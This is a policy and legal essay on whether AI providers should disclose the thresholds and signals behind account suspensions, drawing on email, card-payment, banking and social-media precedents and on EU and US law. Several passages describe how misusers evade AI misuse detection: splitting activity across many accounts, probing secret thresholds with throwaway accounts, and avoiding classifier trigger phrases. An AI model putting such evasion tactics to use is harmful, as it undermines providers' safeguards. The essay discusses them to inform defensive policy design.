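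In *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, Cofone and Strandburg (2019) challenge the claim by companies and governments that algorithms must stay secret to prevent gaming. They argue that people can game algorithms only in a narrow range of situations, even after substantial disclosure. If so, an enforcer that wants secrecy should explain how people would use the particular information it is withholding to game its rules.

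Taken together, the models, the experiment and these legal arguments suggest that the fear of gaming justifies withholding information if:

- people could use it to change what the enforcer measures without improving their conduct;
- they would gain more from doing so than it would cost them;
- the enforcer couldn't correct the resulting mistakes at a reasonable cost by adjusting its rule;
- the people most likely to misuse the information couldn't easily discover it themselves.

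### Applying the conditions to the threshold

A suspension threshold only partly meets these conditions. A misuser who knows it can work out when to slow down or switch accounts, but not how to disguise a request. A provider can also make switching accounts harder by verifying identities.

If misusers exploit a published limit, the provider can also lower it. But as in the example with the cutoff of 70, the stricter limit would hurt honest customers, especially those whose requests are often flagged by mistake. For requests too dangerous to tolerate even once, a provider could publish a rule that it will act on the first confirmed violation, which leaves misusers no allowance to exploit.

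Misusers may be able to estimate the threshold even if it is secret. Someone with a supply of $20 accounts can send forbidden requests from each until the provider closes it. The estimate would be rough, because they wouldn't know exactly which requests were flagged and human review would make the results less consistent. But the tutoring firm can't run this test without risking its business, so secrecy may hide the threshold from honest customers more than from misusers.

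### Applying the conditions to the detection signals

Detection signals, like the IRS's audit formula, meet the conditions much more fully. A misuser who knew that a provider flags certain phrases, or new accounts whose traffic rises suddenly, could avoid both with almost no effort. The provider would then have to retrain a classifier with many features, and misusers could start looking for weaknesses in the new version. Even without disclosure, they could look for the signals by trial and error, but this would usually take far more attempts than estimating one threshold.

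Some signals are harder for misusers to change. Someone who wants instructions for a nerve agent can disguise the question but still needs a usable answer, much as Apontador's spammers needed their links. A provider could therefore disclose that it checks answers for such instructions without helping misusers much, as long as it didn't reveal how the classifier recognises the instructions. It could also disclose that it uses verified identity as a signal, since that is expensive to fake repeatedly.

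A provider could use tests like those in Kenya to find out which signals people can easily change. It would have good reason to keep those signals secret, but also to rely on them less, because they would be the first to stop working if they leaked.

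## Have services that publish suspension thresholds been gamed, and would AI services be?

Email services, card networks and social media platforms already publish numerical thresholds at which they restrict or cut off accounts. US regulators have accused card merchants of elaborate schemes to stay under these thresholds, whereas YouTube and Meta report that most people stop breaking the rules after a warning or a strike. People who misuse AI models already spread their activity over many accounts, even though providers keep their thresholds secret, so publishing the thresholds would help them little. It would be more useful to a dishonest business that can't easily replace its account.

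### Bounced emails and spam reports

AWS publishes suspension thresholds for Amazon SES, which businesses use to send bulk email, but not for its AI service, Bedrock. AWS counts bounces, which are messages that fail because the address does not exist, and complaints from recipients who mark a message as spam. Google sets a similar limit for bulk senders, meaning anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages in a day to personal Gmail accounts. The figures below come from AWS's *Amazon SES Sending review process FAQs* and Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*.

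| Measure | Recommended level | First consequence | Further consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon SES, bounces | Below 2% | Review at 5% | Possible pause in sending at 10% |
| Amazon SES, complaints | Below 0.1% | Review at 0.1% | Possible pause in sending at 0.5% |
| Gmail, spam reports | Below 0.1% | Worse delivery above 0.1% | No help with delivery problems above 0.3% |

A sender under review at AWS can keep sending while it fixes the problem. At Gmail, a sender whose spam rate has gone over 0.3% becomes eligible for help again after seven consecutive days below that rate.

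AWS calculates its rates over a "representative volume" of each sender's mail rather than a fixed period. That volume varies between senders and over time, so a customer cannot reproduce the exact figure. But customers can watch an approximate rate and set an alarm for when it gets too high. That is more than most AI providers offer, and it gives customers time to act before a review begins.

AWS does not disclose which addresses are spamtraps or how many hits on them lead to a review or pause. Spamtraps are addresses that no real person uses, which anti-spam organisations maintain to catch senders who buy lists or otherwise use addresses without permission. AWS explains that spamtraps only work if the addresses stay confidential, but it gives no such reason for withholding the number of hits. One possible reason is that honest senders always have some bounces, whereas mail to a spamtrap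 is much stronger evidence of bad practice, so AWS may be willing to publish how many bounces it tolerates but not how many spamtrap hits.

The bounce rate is also fairly hard to game. A sender that removes dead addresses from its list to get below 5% has done what AWS wanted. AWS excludes mail to domains the sender has verified as its own from the calculation, so a company can't lower its rate by writing to itself. Google adds up all mail sent from the same primary domain, which makes it harder to stay under the bulk-sender threshold by dividing mail between addresses. A sender that qualifies as a bulk sender keeps that status permanently, even if it later sends less.

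AWS and Google don't report whether senders behaved better after learning the limits. Their practice shows that a large service can run with public thresholds, but not that it runs better than it would with secret ones.

### Card payments

When a cardholder disputes a charge, the bank may reverse it, which is known as a chargeback. Card networks monitor merchants with many disputes because some of them are defrauding their customers. Visa (2025) publishes the ratio it uses for online and other remote sales:

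ratio = (fraud reports + disputes) ÷ settled transactions

Visa initially classed a merchant in the United States, Canada, Europe or the Asia-Pacific region as excessive if its ratio was at least 2.2% and it had at least 1,500 fraud reports and disputes in a month. Visa lowered the threshold ratio to 1.5% on 1 April 2026, a change it had announced the year before. An enforcer can therefore publish a threshold and still tighten it later.

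Exceeding Visa's threshold leads to fees and demands for better controls, not automatic suspension. *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP)*, a help page from the payment company Checkout.com, lists a fee of $8 for each dispute or fraud report, with a grace period first for merchants that had no other breach in the previous 12 months.

A merchant has to meet both conditions, so one with 50,000 sales and 1,400 cases escapes despite a ratio of 2.8%. The minimum protects small merchants from being penalized for a few unlucky months, but it also gives a large merchant a reason to present itself as several small ones.

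The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has repeatedly accused companies of exploiting such rules. In one case, according to the trade publication PYMNTS, it said that merchants could avoid monitoring by splitting their transactions between accounts, because only those with at least 100 transactions a month were monitored. The FTC alleged that the people behind the online marketer iWorks had at least 293 merchant accounts in 30 corporate names.

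In 2019 the FTC alleged that a Latvian payment processor had opened at least 50 accounts in the names of shell companies for sellers of deceptive "free trials", and had diluted the chargeback rate with thousands of tiny purchases on prepaid gift cards. According to the FTC's *Complaint* (2023), Chargebacks911 sold merchants a similar dilution service for six years. In a 2026 case against Genesis Tech, a group of subscription businesses, the FTC alleged that the group kept registering companies and opening new merchant accounts to avoid fraud monitoring.

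These are accusations, and the FTC chooses its targets, so they don't show how many merchants game the limits. They also don't prove that publishing the limits caused the gaming. A payment processor that helps its clients evade monitoring would presumably know the card networks' rules even if the public did not, because it needs them for its ordinary work. But the cases do show that businesses may use both obvious ways to game a rate, splitting and dilution, when enough money is at stake.

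Visa's current programme partly defends against splitting because it also monitors acquirers, the banks and processors that handle merchants' card payments. It classes an acquirer as above standard if fraud reports and disputes reach 0.5% of transactions across all the acquirer's merchants. A merchant that divides its sales between ten accounts at the same acquirer doesn't change the acquirer's total, so the acquirer still has a reason to find it. This defence is weaker if the merchant uses several acquirers or if the acquirer is helping, as the FTC alleged happened in Latvia.

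### Cash transactions above $10,000

The best-known case of splitting comes from American banking. Since the 1970s, banks have had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government. The threshold is public, so anyone who wants to avoid a report can divide a large sum into smaller ones.

In 1988 a gambler named Waldemar Ratzlaf took $100,000 in cash to a casino in Nevada to pay part of a debt. The casino told him that it would have to report the cash payment, but not a cashier's cheque. It lent him a limousine and an employee to take him to local banks, where he bought cheques for less than $10,000 each.

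Congress had responded to this kind of evasion two years earlier by making it a crime, known as structuring, to split up money to avoid the report, even if the money is legal. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court overturned Ratzlaf's conviction because prosecutors had not proved that he knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed the requirement to prove such knowledge the same year.

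Banks must also report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more, including apparent structuring, and must not tell the customer about the report. Someone who stays just below the public $10,000 threshold may therefore still trigger a different report.

The law against splitting deposits has also caused harm. Some businesses make frequent deposits below $10,000 for ordinary reasons, such as an insurance policy that limits the cash they can keep on the premises. In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration found that the IRS had enforced the structuring law mainly against people whose money came from legal sources. In 2019 Congress barred the IRS from seizing money for structuring unless it came from an illegal source or the splitting was meant to hide another crime.

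An AI provider can't make splitting a crime, but its terms can forbid customers from using extra accounts to get around a limit. It would then have to tell those customers apart from legitimate ones, such as an agency with one account per client or a developer with separate accounts for testing and for a live product. If the rule against splitting were careless, the provider could wrongly suspend these legitimate customers, even if publishing the threshold prevented other wrongful suspensions.

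### Strikes on YouTube and Facebook

YouTube usually gives a warning for a first violation of its content rules. After that, a strike blocks the channel from uploading for one week, and a second strike within 90 days blocks it from posting for two weeks. A third strike in the same 90 days may lead YouTube to remove the channel permanently. YouTube tells the owner what it removed, which policy the content broke and how to appeal, so the owner can keep an exact count of strikes.

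A misuser gains little from knowing this number because it is so low. Two violations every three months are too few to sustain a channel whose main attraction is violations. YouTube can also close a channel without warning for a single case of severe abuse, and it does not define every such case in advance. If it restricts someone's channel, it forbids them from using another to get around the restriction and may close all their channels if they try.

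YouTube reported in a 2019 blog post, *Making our strikes system clear and consistent*, that 94% of people who received a first strike never got a second. It offered this as evidence that the system works, but the figure has no comparison group. Some of those people would have stopped anyway, and others may have left YouTube or broken the rules again without getting caught.

In *Enforcing Our Community Standards* (2018), Facebook refused to say how many strikes led to a block or permanent suspension because "we don't want people to game the system". In 2021, after reviewing Donald Trump's suspension, the Oversight Board, a body Facebook had set up to review its content decisions, recommended greater transparency about strikes. Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, has since published most of these thresholds.

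According to Meta's *Restricting accounts*, most first strikes bring only a warning. After two to six strikes, Meta can restrict particular features, such as posting in groups. The seventh strike stops a Facebook user from creating any content for one day, the eighth for three days, the ninth for seven days, and the tenth and any later strike for 30 days. More serious violations can bring extra restrictions from the first strike. Users can see their violations and some of their restrictions on an account page.

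In 2023, Meta raised the threshold for blocking users from creating content to seven strikes. In *How We're Improving Facebook's Penalty System*, Bickert (2023) reported that nearly 80% of users with few strikes did not break the rules again in the next 60 days. She argued that the old 30-day blocks had frustrated well-meaning people and made patterns of violations harder to spot, which sometimes let bad actors stay longer. She didn't expect the change to materially affect how much prohibited content people saw, because Meta would still remove the same posts.

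Neither the 80% figure nor YouTube's measures the effect of publishing a threshold, because the people counted had also received a warning or an explanation. Still, Meta had cited gaming as its reason for secrecy, and it later told users that they could usually collect six strikes before it blocked them from posting.

Meta still doesn't publish the number of strikes at which it permanently disables an account. The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), its first case about a permanent ban, urged social media companies to publish that threshold too. It also found that one Meta page put the 30-day block at five strikes and another put it at ten. Users can't rely on published thresholds when a company's pages contradict each other.

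The case concerned an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers. Meta had restricted it ten times within a year, including seven times for 30 days. The owner kept breaking the rules and was close to the secret threshold when Meta closed the account for two posts that showed a bullseye over a journalist's face. The secret threshold had not deterred him, but the penalties may have been too weak to deter him wherever Meta set the threshold, because on Instagram the restrictions only stopped him from broadcasting live.

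More than 750 people and organisations sent the board comments that met its terms. Many said they didn't know why Meta had disabled their accounts, or that it had wrongly accused them of posting child abuse material. People with a grievance are more likely to comment, so the comments don't measure how often Meta gets it wrong. But a strike limit would not have explained those bans. McConnell, a board member, writes in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed* that users often can't appeal, or find the process opaque or impractical.

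Bans on social media also fail to keep some people out. In February 2019, Facebook removed 22 pages linked to the conspiracy website Infowars because the people running them had previously run pages it had banned, according to The Washington Times (2019).

### Do people behave better when they can see the rules?

Experiments on this question mostly concern rules and explanations, not numerical limits, and the best-known ones predate current AI services. In *Preventing harassment and increasing group participation through social norms in 2,190 online science discussions* (2019), J. Nathan Matias randomly chose which discussions on a Reddit science forum with 13 million subscribers would begin with a notice of the forum's rules. The notice raised newcomers' compliance with the rules by about eight percentage points and the number of newcomers who took part by 70% on average.

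In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (2019), Shagun Jhaver, Amy Bruckman and Eric Gilbert studied a sample of 32 million Reddit posts and found that people who received an explanation when moderators removed a post were less likely to have later posts removed. The study was not randomised, so moderators who explain their decisions may differ from others in ways that also affect users' behaviour. Explanations from automated programs did about as well as those written by people, which matters to an AI provider that can't write to every customer by hand.

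Later work suggests that explanations also affect people who merely read them. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (2024), by Jhaver, Himanshu Rathi and Koustuv Saha, compared Reddit users who had seen explanations of other people's removals with similar users who had not. Those who had seen them went on to post more, which is evidence of greater participation but not of better compliance.

Ignorance of the rules seems common. In a Meta survey about violations, over 44% of Instagram respondents said they hadn't known the rule, according to Meta's *Creating Opportunities to Remove Strikes through Policy Education*, though some may have said so as an excuse. Meta now lets some users remove a strike by completing a short course. Its *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* records that more than 7.1 million Facebook users were eligible in a three-month period of early 2025.

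For API customers, these findings support clear rules and an explanation of each flag more strongly than they support a published threshold. The tutoring firm could pass an explanation on to the pupil who typed the question, or use it to correct its filter. Neither the firm nor the pupil would learn what to change from a limit of 500 flags a month.

### What misusers of AI services already do

Some of the reports that AI providers publish on misuse they have detected describe people who operate many accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who moved from one ChatGPT account to another as the work progressed. Any one of those accounts would have accumulated few flags toward a monthly suspension threshold.

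Anthropic reported a much larger case in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. The company accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, no more than a small legitimate business might have. Most of the requests would probably have looked harmless individually, so the damage came from their volume.

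In both cases the operators spread out their activity even though no suspension threshold had been published. They may have had other reasons for doing so, including usage limits and, in the second case, Anthropic's ban on customers in China. The reports also cover only misuse that the providers discovered, which leaves out anyone who stayed below a threshold and went unnoticed, so we can't tell from them how many misusers a published threshold would help.

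### How much would a published limit help them?

How much a published threshold would help misusers depends heavily on the price of a new account. A misuser with a supply of $20 accounts can estimate a secret threshold by trial and error. Secrecy therefore protects a provider best where accounts are expensive, but those are also the accounts that honest businesses most need to keep.

The card cases suggest that businesses with a lot to lose from suspension would exploit a published limit. The companies that the FTC accused had substantial revenue and needed continued access to the card networks to collect it. The five products named in the Genesis Tech complaint brought in nearly $250 million between early 2023 and mid-2025. The equivalent customer of an AI provider might be an app that makes money by letting its users generate prohibited material. It would have good reason to keep its flags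 just under the limit, and enough money to open more accounts when it needed them.

For this kind of misuse, a provider's ability to connect accounts matters more than whether its threshold is secret. If a limit of 100 flags a month applies to each account separately, a company with 50 accounts can collect 4,950 flags a month without reaching it. If the provider recognises that one company controls all the accounts, it can apply the limit to their total, as Google does with mail from one domain. Publishing the threshold is risky for a provider that can't do this, but keeping it secret doesn't solve the problem.

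The harm from a single violation also matters. One unwanted email is a nuisance, and a cardholder can often recover a disputed payment. AWS, Google and Visa can tolerate some of each because the damage mostly builds up with volume. The same is true of insults and spam written by an AI model, but not of instructions for a nerve agent. The services that publish limits treat severe violations differently. AWS can pause an account without a review if the problem is very serious, and YouTube and Meta can close one after a single severe violation.

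The limits that other services publish also count events that the account holder can usually see. A mail server reports a bounce, a cardholder disputes a charge, and YouTube names the video that earned a strike. An AI provider's flag is a classifier's estimate, and the API customer often never learns about it. A limit on confirmed violations, with a notice of each one and a chance to appeal, would be much closer to what YouTube publishes. The provider would also have to check each flag before counting it, which would cost more but remove many false positives.

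## What must a provider tell a suspended customer by law?

YouTube and Meta must by law tell European users why they lost an account, but API customers have no clear right to an explanation. Three European laws require companies to give reasons for suspensions or automated decisions. These laws protect people who store content with an online service, traders who sell through a marketplace, and individuals whose personal data a computer has assessed. A company that sends requests to an AI model is usually in none of these groups. In the United States, its rights depend mostly on its contract with the provider.

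### Reasons and warnings under the Digital Services Act

The EU's *Digital Services Act* (2022) sets rules for companies that carry, store or publish other people's information. Under the Act, users can be businesses or individuals. A host, which stores information at a user's request, has more duties than a company that only transmits it. An online platform, which also shows the information to the public, has more duties than a host.

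Article 14 requires all of these companies to explain in their terms any restrictions on the information users may provide, and to describe the procedures and tools used to enforce them, including algorithms and human review. A company can probably comply with a general description, similar to those AI providers already publish of their classifiers.

Article 17 applies to hosts. A host that suspends an account because of illegal or prohibited content must send the user a "clear and specific statement of reasons". The host must give the facts it relied on, the rule the user broke and why the content broke it, and the ways to challenge the decision. It must also say whether it used automated tools to find the content or decide what to do about it.

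The article doesn't mention thresholds. But if a host closes an account for reaching 500 violations, that total is arguably one of the facts the host relied on. A user who learned the total would know that the threshold was no higher than 500.

Hosts don't have to explain their decisions to people who spread deceptive commercial content in bulk, for example through bots or fake accounts. The Santa Clara Principles allow a similar exception for spam. Explanations in such cases are of little use to honest users and could help spammers adjust their next batch.

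Article 20 gives users of online platforms at least six months to complain about a suspension, free of charge, and the platform can't use software alone to decide the complaint. Article 21 lets users take the dispute to an independent body, whose decision does not bind either side. Small platforms are exempt from both articles.

Article 23 comes closest to regulating a suspension threshold. It requires platforms to suspend users who frequently provide manifestly illegal content, but only for a reasonable period and after a warning. Platforms must consider the number of illegal items in a given period, their share of everything the user provided, how serious they were and, where possible, the user's intention. An AI provider faces almost the same choices when it decides whether to count flags, calculate a rate or give some flags more weight.

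The platform must also set out its policy on such misuse in its terms and give examples of the facts and circumstances it considers, but it does not have to publish a numerical threshold. For example, a marketplace could explain that it would normally suspend a seller if three of their ten listings were for illegal weapons, but might only warn a seller if it were three of 10,000. This would show customers roughly how the marketplace weighs the number of illegal listings against their share of the total, without telling dishonest sellers exactly how many they could post before being suspended.

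Even for platforms, this duty is narrow. It covers manifestly illegal content, whereas AI usage policies also prohibit much that is lawful.

### Does the Act cover an API?

An AI service can be a host for only some of what it does. Under the Act, hosting means storing information that a user provides, at that user's request. When the tutoring firm sends a pupil's question through an API, it wants an answer and has not asked the provider to store anything. The provider may keep a copy for some weeks, but for its own purpose of detecting abuse. The model also generates the answer, so the answer is hard to describe as information the customer provided.

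The argument that the service is a host is stronger if the customer uploads files or saves conversations on the provider's computers. A customer suspended over an uploaded file could argue that the provider owed it a statement of reasons, but that argument would be much weaker if the provider had acted only on flagged requests. A feature that lets users publish their conversations or apps could also make the provider an online platform, at least for that feature.

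Anthropic's reports under the Act, the first of which covers May to December 2025, are only for "certain features of Claude.ai", its consumer service. This scope reflects the company's reading of the law, which a regulator or court could read more broadly, but it suggests that API customers cannot count on receiving a statement of reasons.

If the firm runs a forum where pupils post their answers, it is itself a host and would have to explain to a pupil why it closed their forum account, even though its AI provider might not have to explain to the firm why it cut off the model on which the whole product depends.

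### The rules for traders on online marketplaces

The EU's Platform-to-Business Regulation of 2019 was meant for companies that depend on a larger company. It covers online services that help businesses reach consumers, such as marketplaces, app stores and hotel booking sites. Parts of it also apply to search engines.

Article 3 requires a marketplace's terms to state the grounds on which it may suspend or terminate a business. Under Article 4, the marketplace must give the business its reasons by the time a suspension takes effect, and at least 30 days before ending the service altogether. The reasons must refer to specific facts and to the relevant ground in the terms. The business can then dispute them through the marketplace's complaints system.

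These protections are weakest for businesses with many violations. A marketplace that can show that a trader repeatedly broke its terms may terminate its service to the trader without the 30 days' notice or a statement of reasons. The regulation does not specify how many violations count as repeated.

A plain API falls outside these rules because the AI provider does not connect the tutoring firm with its pupils. The firm finds them and sells to them through its own website, using the API as one part of its product. The regulation might apply if the firm sold lessons through a store inside the provider's chatbot.

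The regulation also contains a useful test for what companies may keep secret. Article 5 requires marketplaces and search engines to disclose the main factors that determine a business's ranking, and why some matter more than others. But they don't have to disclose their algorithms, or any information that would "with reasonable certainty" let someone deceive or harm consumers by manipulating search results. This test is stricter than exemption 7(E) of the US Freedom of Information Act, which requires only that disclosure could reasonably be expected to risk circumvention of the law. A company that applied the European test to its suspension criteria would need to explain how someone could exploit each piece of information it withheld.

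In November 2025, the European Commission proposed repealing the regulation in its Digital Omnibus package. It argued that newer laws largely covered the same issues, although its proposal would have kept Article 4 until the end of 2032. Göhsl (2026) pointed out in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus* that the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the largest technology companies, relies on the regulation's definitions.

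National governments wanted to keep more of the regulation. The Council of the EU's May draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), retains the articles on terms, suspensions, ranking and complaints, partly to keep "the necessary level of protection for business users". By June the governments largely agreed on this part of the package, according to the Council's *Guidance for further work* (2026). They agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, but Parliament did not yet have one, as Rijo (2026) reported in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. The regulation was therefore still in force in late October 2026, and its rules on suspension may well survive.

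### The right to an explanation of an automated decision

An Austrian phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment had found that she could not afford it. Dun & Bradstreet, which made the assessment, told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". The information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good. When she asked for a better explanation, the firm claimed that giving one would reveal a trade secret.

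Her case depended on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. When such a decision is allowed under a contract or by consent, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the result. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

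In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU held that the GDPR right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision is a right to an explanation. The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in terms the person can understand. An expert in the Austrian proceedings had wanted the company to hand over its formula, but the Court held that a complex formula would not be a sufficient explanation by itself. It suggested that telling the person how far different data would have changed the result might be enough.

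An explanation of that kind could reveal roughly where a suspension threshold lies. Suppose a freelance developer loses an account after 520 flags in a month, and the provider explains that 480 would not have led to suspension. The developer now knows that the threshold is between 481 and 520. The ruling doesn't require every company to explain its decisions this way, and a provider might satisfy a court by describing the kinds of requests that counted against the developer. But a provider that suspends people automatically at a fixed number could struggle to explain its decision without mentioning that number.

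The Court of Justice also ruled that when a company says an explanation would expose a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. EU law does not allow a general exclusion like Austria's, the court held, which normally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. A judge could therefore examine a provider's threshold in confidence, as GAO does with the IRS's audit criteria, and withhold the figure from the customer.

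A provider might avoid Article 22 by having staff review each suspension, as Microsoft does in harder cases, but a token review may not be enough. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement was little more than symbolic in some of Uber's decisions to close drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. It ordered Uber to tell the drivers affected more about how it had made those decisions.

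Companies can't use any of these rights, because the GDPR protects only information about identifiable human beings. The freelance developer may qualify, but if the tutoring firm is a company, it doesn't, even if the suspension puts it out of business. A pupil whom the provider had blocked individually might have a claim, but would have to show that losing access to a tutoring app significantly affected them.

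These rights could also change, because the Digital Omnibus would amend the GDPR. A draft report in Parliament would largely keep an earlier parliamentary draft's proposed safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

### What American contracts promise

No general American law requires a company to explain why it has stopped serving a business customer, so the first place to look is the contract. The providers' standard terms differ considerably. As they stood in 2025:

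- Google Cloud's terms, which cover Vertex AI, promised to notify a customer of a policy violation and allow 24 hours to correct it before suspension. Google could suspend immediately in some cases, such as a threat to its services, but would explain the basis for a suspension on request.
- AWS's customer agreement allowed it to suspend a customer immediately upon notice if it determined that the customer or one of its end users had broken the agreement.
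- Anthropic's commercial terms allowed suspension if the company reasonably believed that a customer or user was breaking certain rules. Anthropic promised only reasonable efforts to give written notice, and excluded liability for the customer's losses.

Google's promise to explain "the basis" for a suspension was more useful than anything in the other two, though the explanation need not list the flagged requests. None of these clauses committed the provider to a particular number of flags.

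American contracts also carry an implied duty of good faith, which stops one side from using its discretion to deprive the other of what it bargained for. But in *Carma Developers v. Marathon Development* (1992), the California Supreme Court held that this duty can't prohibit something the contract expressly permits. Customers who agreed to a broad suspension clause therefore have difficulty arguing that the provider used it in bad faith.

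A suspended user may gain little from contract law, as *Murphy v. Twitter* (2021) shows. Twitter permanently suspended the journalist Meghan Murphy over posts about transgender people. She argued that the company had changed its rules without the promised notice and applied the new rules to her earlier posts. A California appeals court rejected her claims, partly because Twitter's terms allowed it to suspend accounts at any time for any reason or none. The court also relied on Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from many claims about other people's content. It is less clear whether an AI provider could use that law against a paying customer.

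An API customer has a better argument if its contract requires the provider to reasonably believe that the customer broke the policy before suspending it. In the earlier example of a customer with 100,000 requests a day, about 81% of the flags were false. A provider that knew its classifier was wrong that often, and suspended the customer on a raw count without reading any of the requests, would struggle to show that its belief was reasonable. The customer might also obtain the threshold during a lawsuit, although a judge could order its lawyers to keep it confidential. But the case could take years, and the customer's product might not survive a month without the model.

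### Could an American law require an explanation?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government can usually require a business to disclose factual and uncontroversial information about its services if the requirement is justified and not unduly burdensome. Courts examine other compelled speech much more strictly.

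In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws that restricted how large social media platforms could moderate content and required them to explain individual decisions to users. One federal appeals court blocked Florida's explanation requirement because of the burden on platforms. It noted that the law required a thorough rationale for each decision, and that YouTube had removed more than a billion comments in three months. Another appeals court upheld the Texas explanation requirement.

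In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court set aside both rulings because neither court had properly considered the full range of services the laws covered. It sent the cases back and told the courts to ask whether the required explanations would unduly burden the platforms' expression. The Court did not decide whether a state may require an explanation for every moderation decision.

Requiring providers to explain suspensions to API customers would be easier to defend because the burden would be smaller. A provider suspends far fewer business accounts than YouTube removes comments, and it could take much of the explanation from its existing records. It is also unclear whether suspending an API customer is expression. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, concurring in *Moody*, doubted whether a platform makes a protected choice when it leaves an AI tool to decide what counts as hateful. Much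 the same doubt applies when a provider leaves a classifier to decide which customers broke its policies.

But a law that dictates what the explanation must contain could conflict with the First Amendment. In 2022 California passed a law requiring large social media companies to report how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation, and how often they acted against each. X Corp., which owns X (formerly Twitter), sued. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that the reporting requirement probably violated the First Amendment, because it forced companies to reveal their opinions on politically divisive subjects. California settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce that part of the law.

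The ruling makes it risky for a state to require AI providers to publish detailed definitions of hateful or misleading requests. A law that required them to publish a figure, such as 500 flags a month, might be easier to defend, because a provider can state a number without expressing a political opinion. The provider could reply that the number is meaningless without the definition of a violation, which would again involve the controversial subjects.

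American law already requires explanations in lending, which is a comparable area. Lenders that refuse credit generally have to give applicants, including some businesses, their specific reasons. If an applicant's score was too low, federal rules require the lender to identify the main reasons for the low score, such as missed payments, rather than just report that the applicant didn't qualify. The lender doesn't have to publish the score that would have been enough.

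### Which of the five items does the law require?

A company that uses only a plain API has no clear legal right to any of the five items that a provider could disclose. The position is better for some other users of AI services in the EU:

| Information | Company using a plain API | User of an AI service that hosts or publishes content (EU) | Individual suspended entirely by software (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
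| Conduct rule | No specific duty | Yes, in the terms | Only as far as it explains the decision |
| Enforcement ladder | Only what the contract promises | Procedures in the terms; platforms must also explain their policy on repeated illegal content | Right to human intervention and to contest the decision |
| Numerical threshold | No | No, but platforms must give examples of what they consider | Possibly, if the explanation would be inadequate without it |
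| Detection signals | No | A general description of the tools | The data and principles used, but not the full algorithm |
| Reasons in a particular case | Only what the contract promises | Yes, except for deceptive bulk content | Yes, subject to a balance with trade secrets |

API customers therefore learn most of what they know about enforcement from voluntary disclosure or their contracts. Of the rights it lacks, the tutoring firm would benefit most from the right to a statement of reasons. European law already guarantees this to traders suspended from a marketplace and to people whose accounts a social media platform has closed.

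## Can providers disclose some of the criteria and withhold the rest?

A provider can publish some of its criteria, share others only with certain customers, or let an outsider check the ones it keeps secret. The table lists eight ways to do this, and a provider could combine several.

| Design | What an honest customer learns | What a misuser learns |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the enforcement ladder but not the detection signals | What happens after a warning, and how soon | When to abandon an account |
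| Promise a warning and time to fix the problem | That it won't lose access overnight | That it can carry on until the warning |
| Show each customer its own flags in private | How many flags it has, and for what | Which requests escape the classifier |
| Publish a safe level below the real threshold | How many flags it can collect without risk | The same |
| Draw the threshold at random from a published range | Its odds of suspension at any number of flags | The same |
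| Give the exact threshold to verified customers in confidence | The threshold | Nothing, unless someone leaks it |
| Block one end user before suspending the account | Which user caused the trouble | That a new identity may restore access |
| Let an auditor or a mathematical proof confirm that the provider follows its secret rule | That the same rule applies to everyone | Almost nothing |

### A published ladder and a promised warning

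Publishing the enforcement ladder has very little downside for a provider and doesn't help anyone disguise a request. OpenAI and Google already do it to some extent. The tutoring firm can learn from OpenAI's guide that it will usually have seven days to act after a warning email. But it most needs to know how many more flags would trigger that email, and the enforcement ladder doesn't include that.

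A guaranteed warning partly makes up for this, because it alerts a customer that has reached a threshold while there is still time to act. Google Cloud's 2025 terms gave customers 24 hours in most cases, which may not be enough for a small firm that gets the email on a Saturday.

Warning customers before suspending them allows some abuse to continue. Suppose a provider warns an account at 300 flags and then waits seven days before suspending it. A misuser who collects 50 flags a day could add another 350 before losing access. The provider could reduce the damage by blocking every flagged request during that week and refusing a second grace period within the same year. But a misuser with a supply of $20 accounts would switch to the next one after the warning.

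A promise to warn customers before suspending them needs an exception for the gravest violations, but the exception could make the promise worthless. If the provider can skip the warning whenever it considers a violation severe, a firm whose pupils ask innocent questions about explosives could be suspended without warning because of a false positive. To prevent this, the provider could list the subjects the exception covers and have a person read the requests before applying the exception.

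### Private flag counts

If the tutoring firm could see its own flags, with examples, it might find that most came from one chemistry worksheet. It could then adjust its filter or dispute the flags. It might also notice that someone had stolen its key. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) reports that some recent misuse involved stolen customer credentials, and that this is hard to detect without monitoring traffic.

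Microsoft's dashboard comes closest to this design. Other providers have no record of past requests to show some customers, because those customers don't let them keep any data. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards system could solve this problem by storing the data in cloud infrastructure that the customer controls. The system entered public beta in November 2026 and helps customers spot misuse spread across many requests (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*). Anthropic presents it as a way to detect misuse while protecting privacy, not as a way for customers to see how close they are to suspension.

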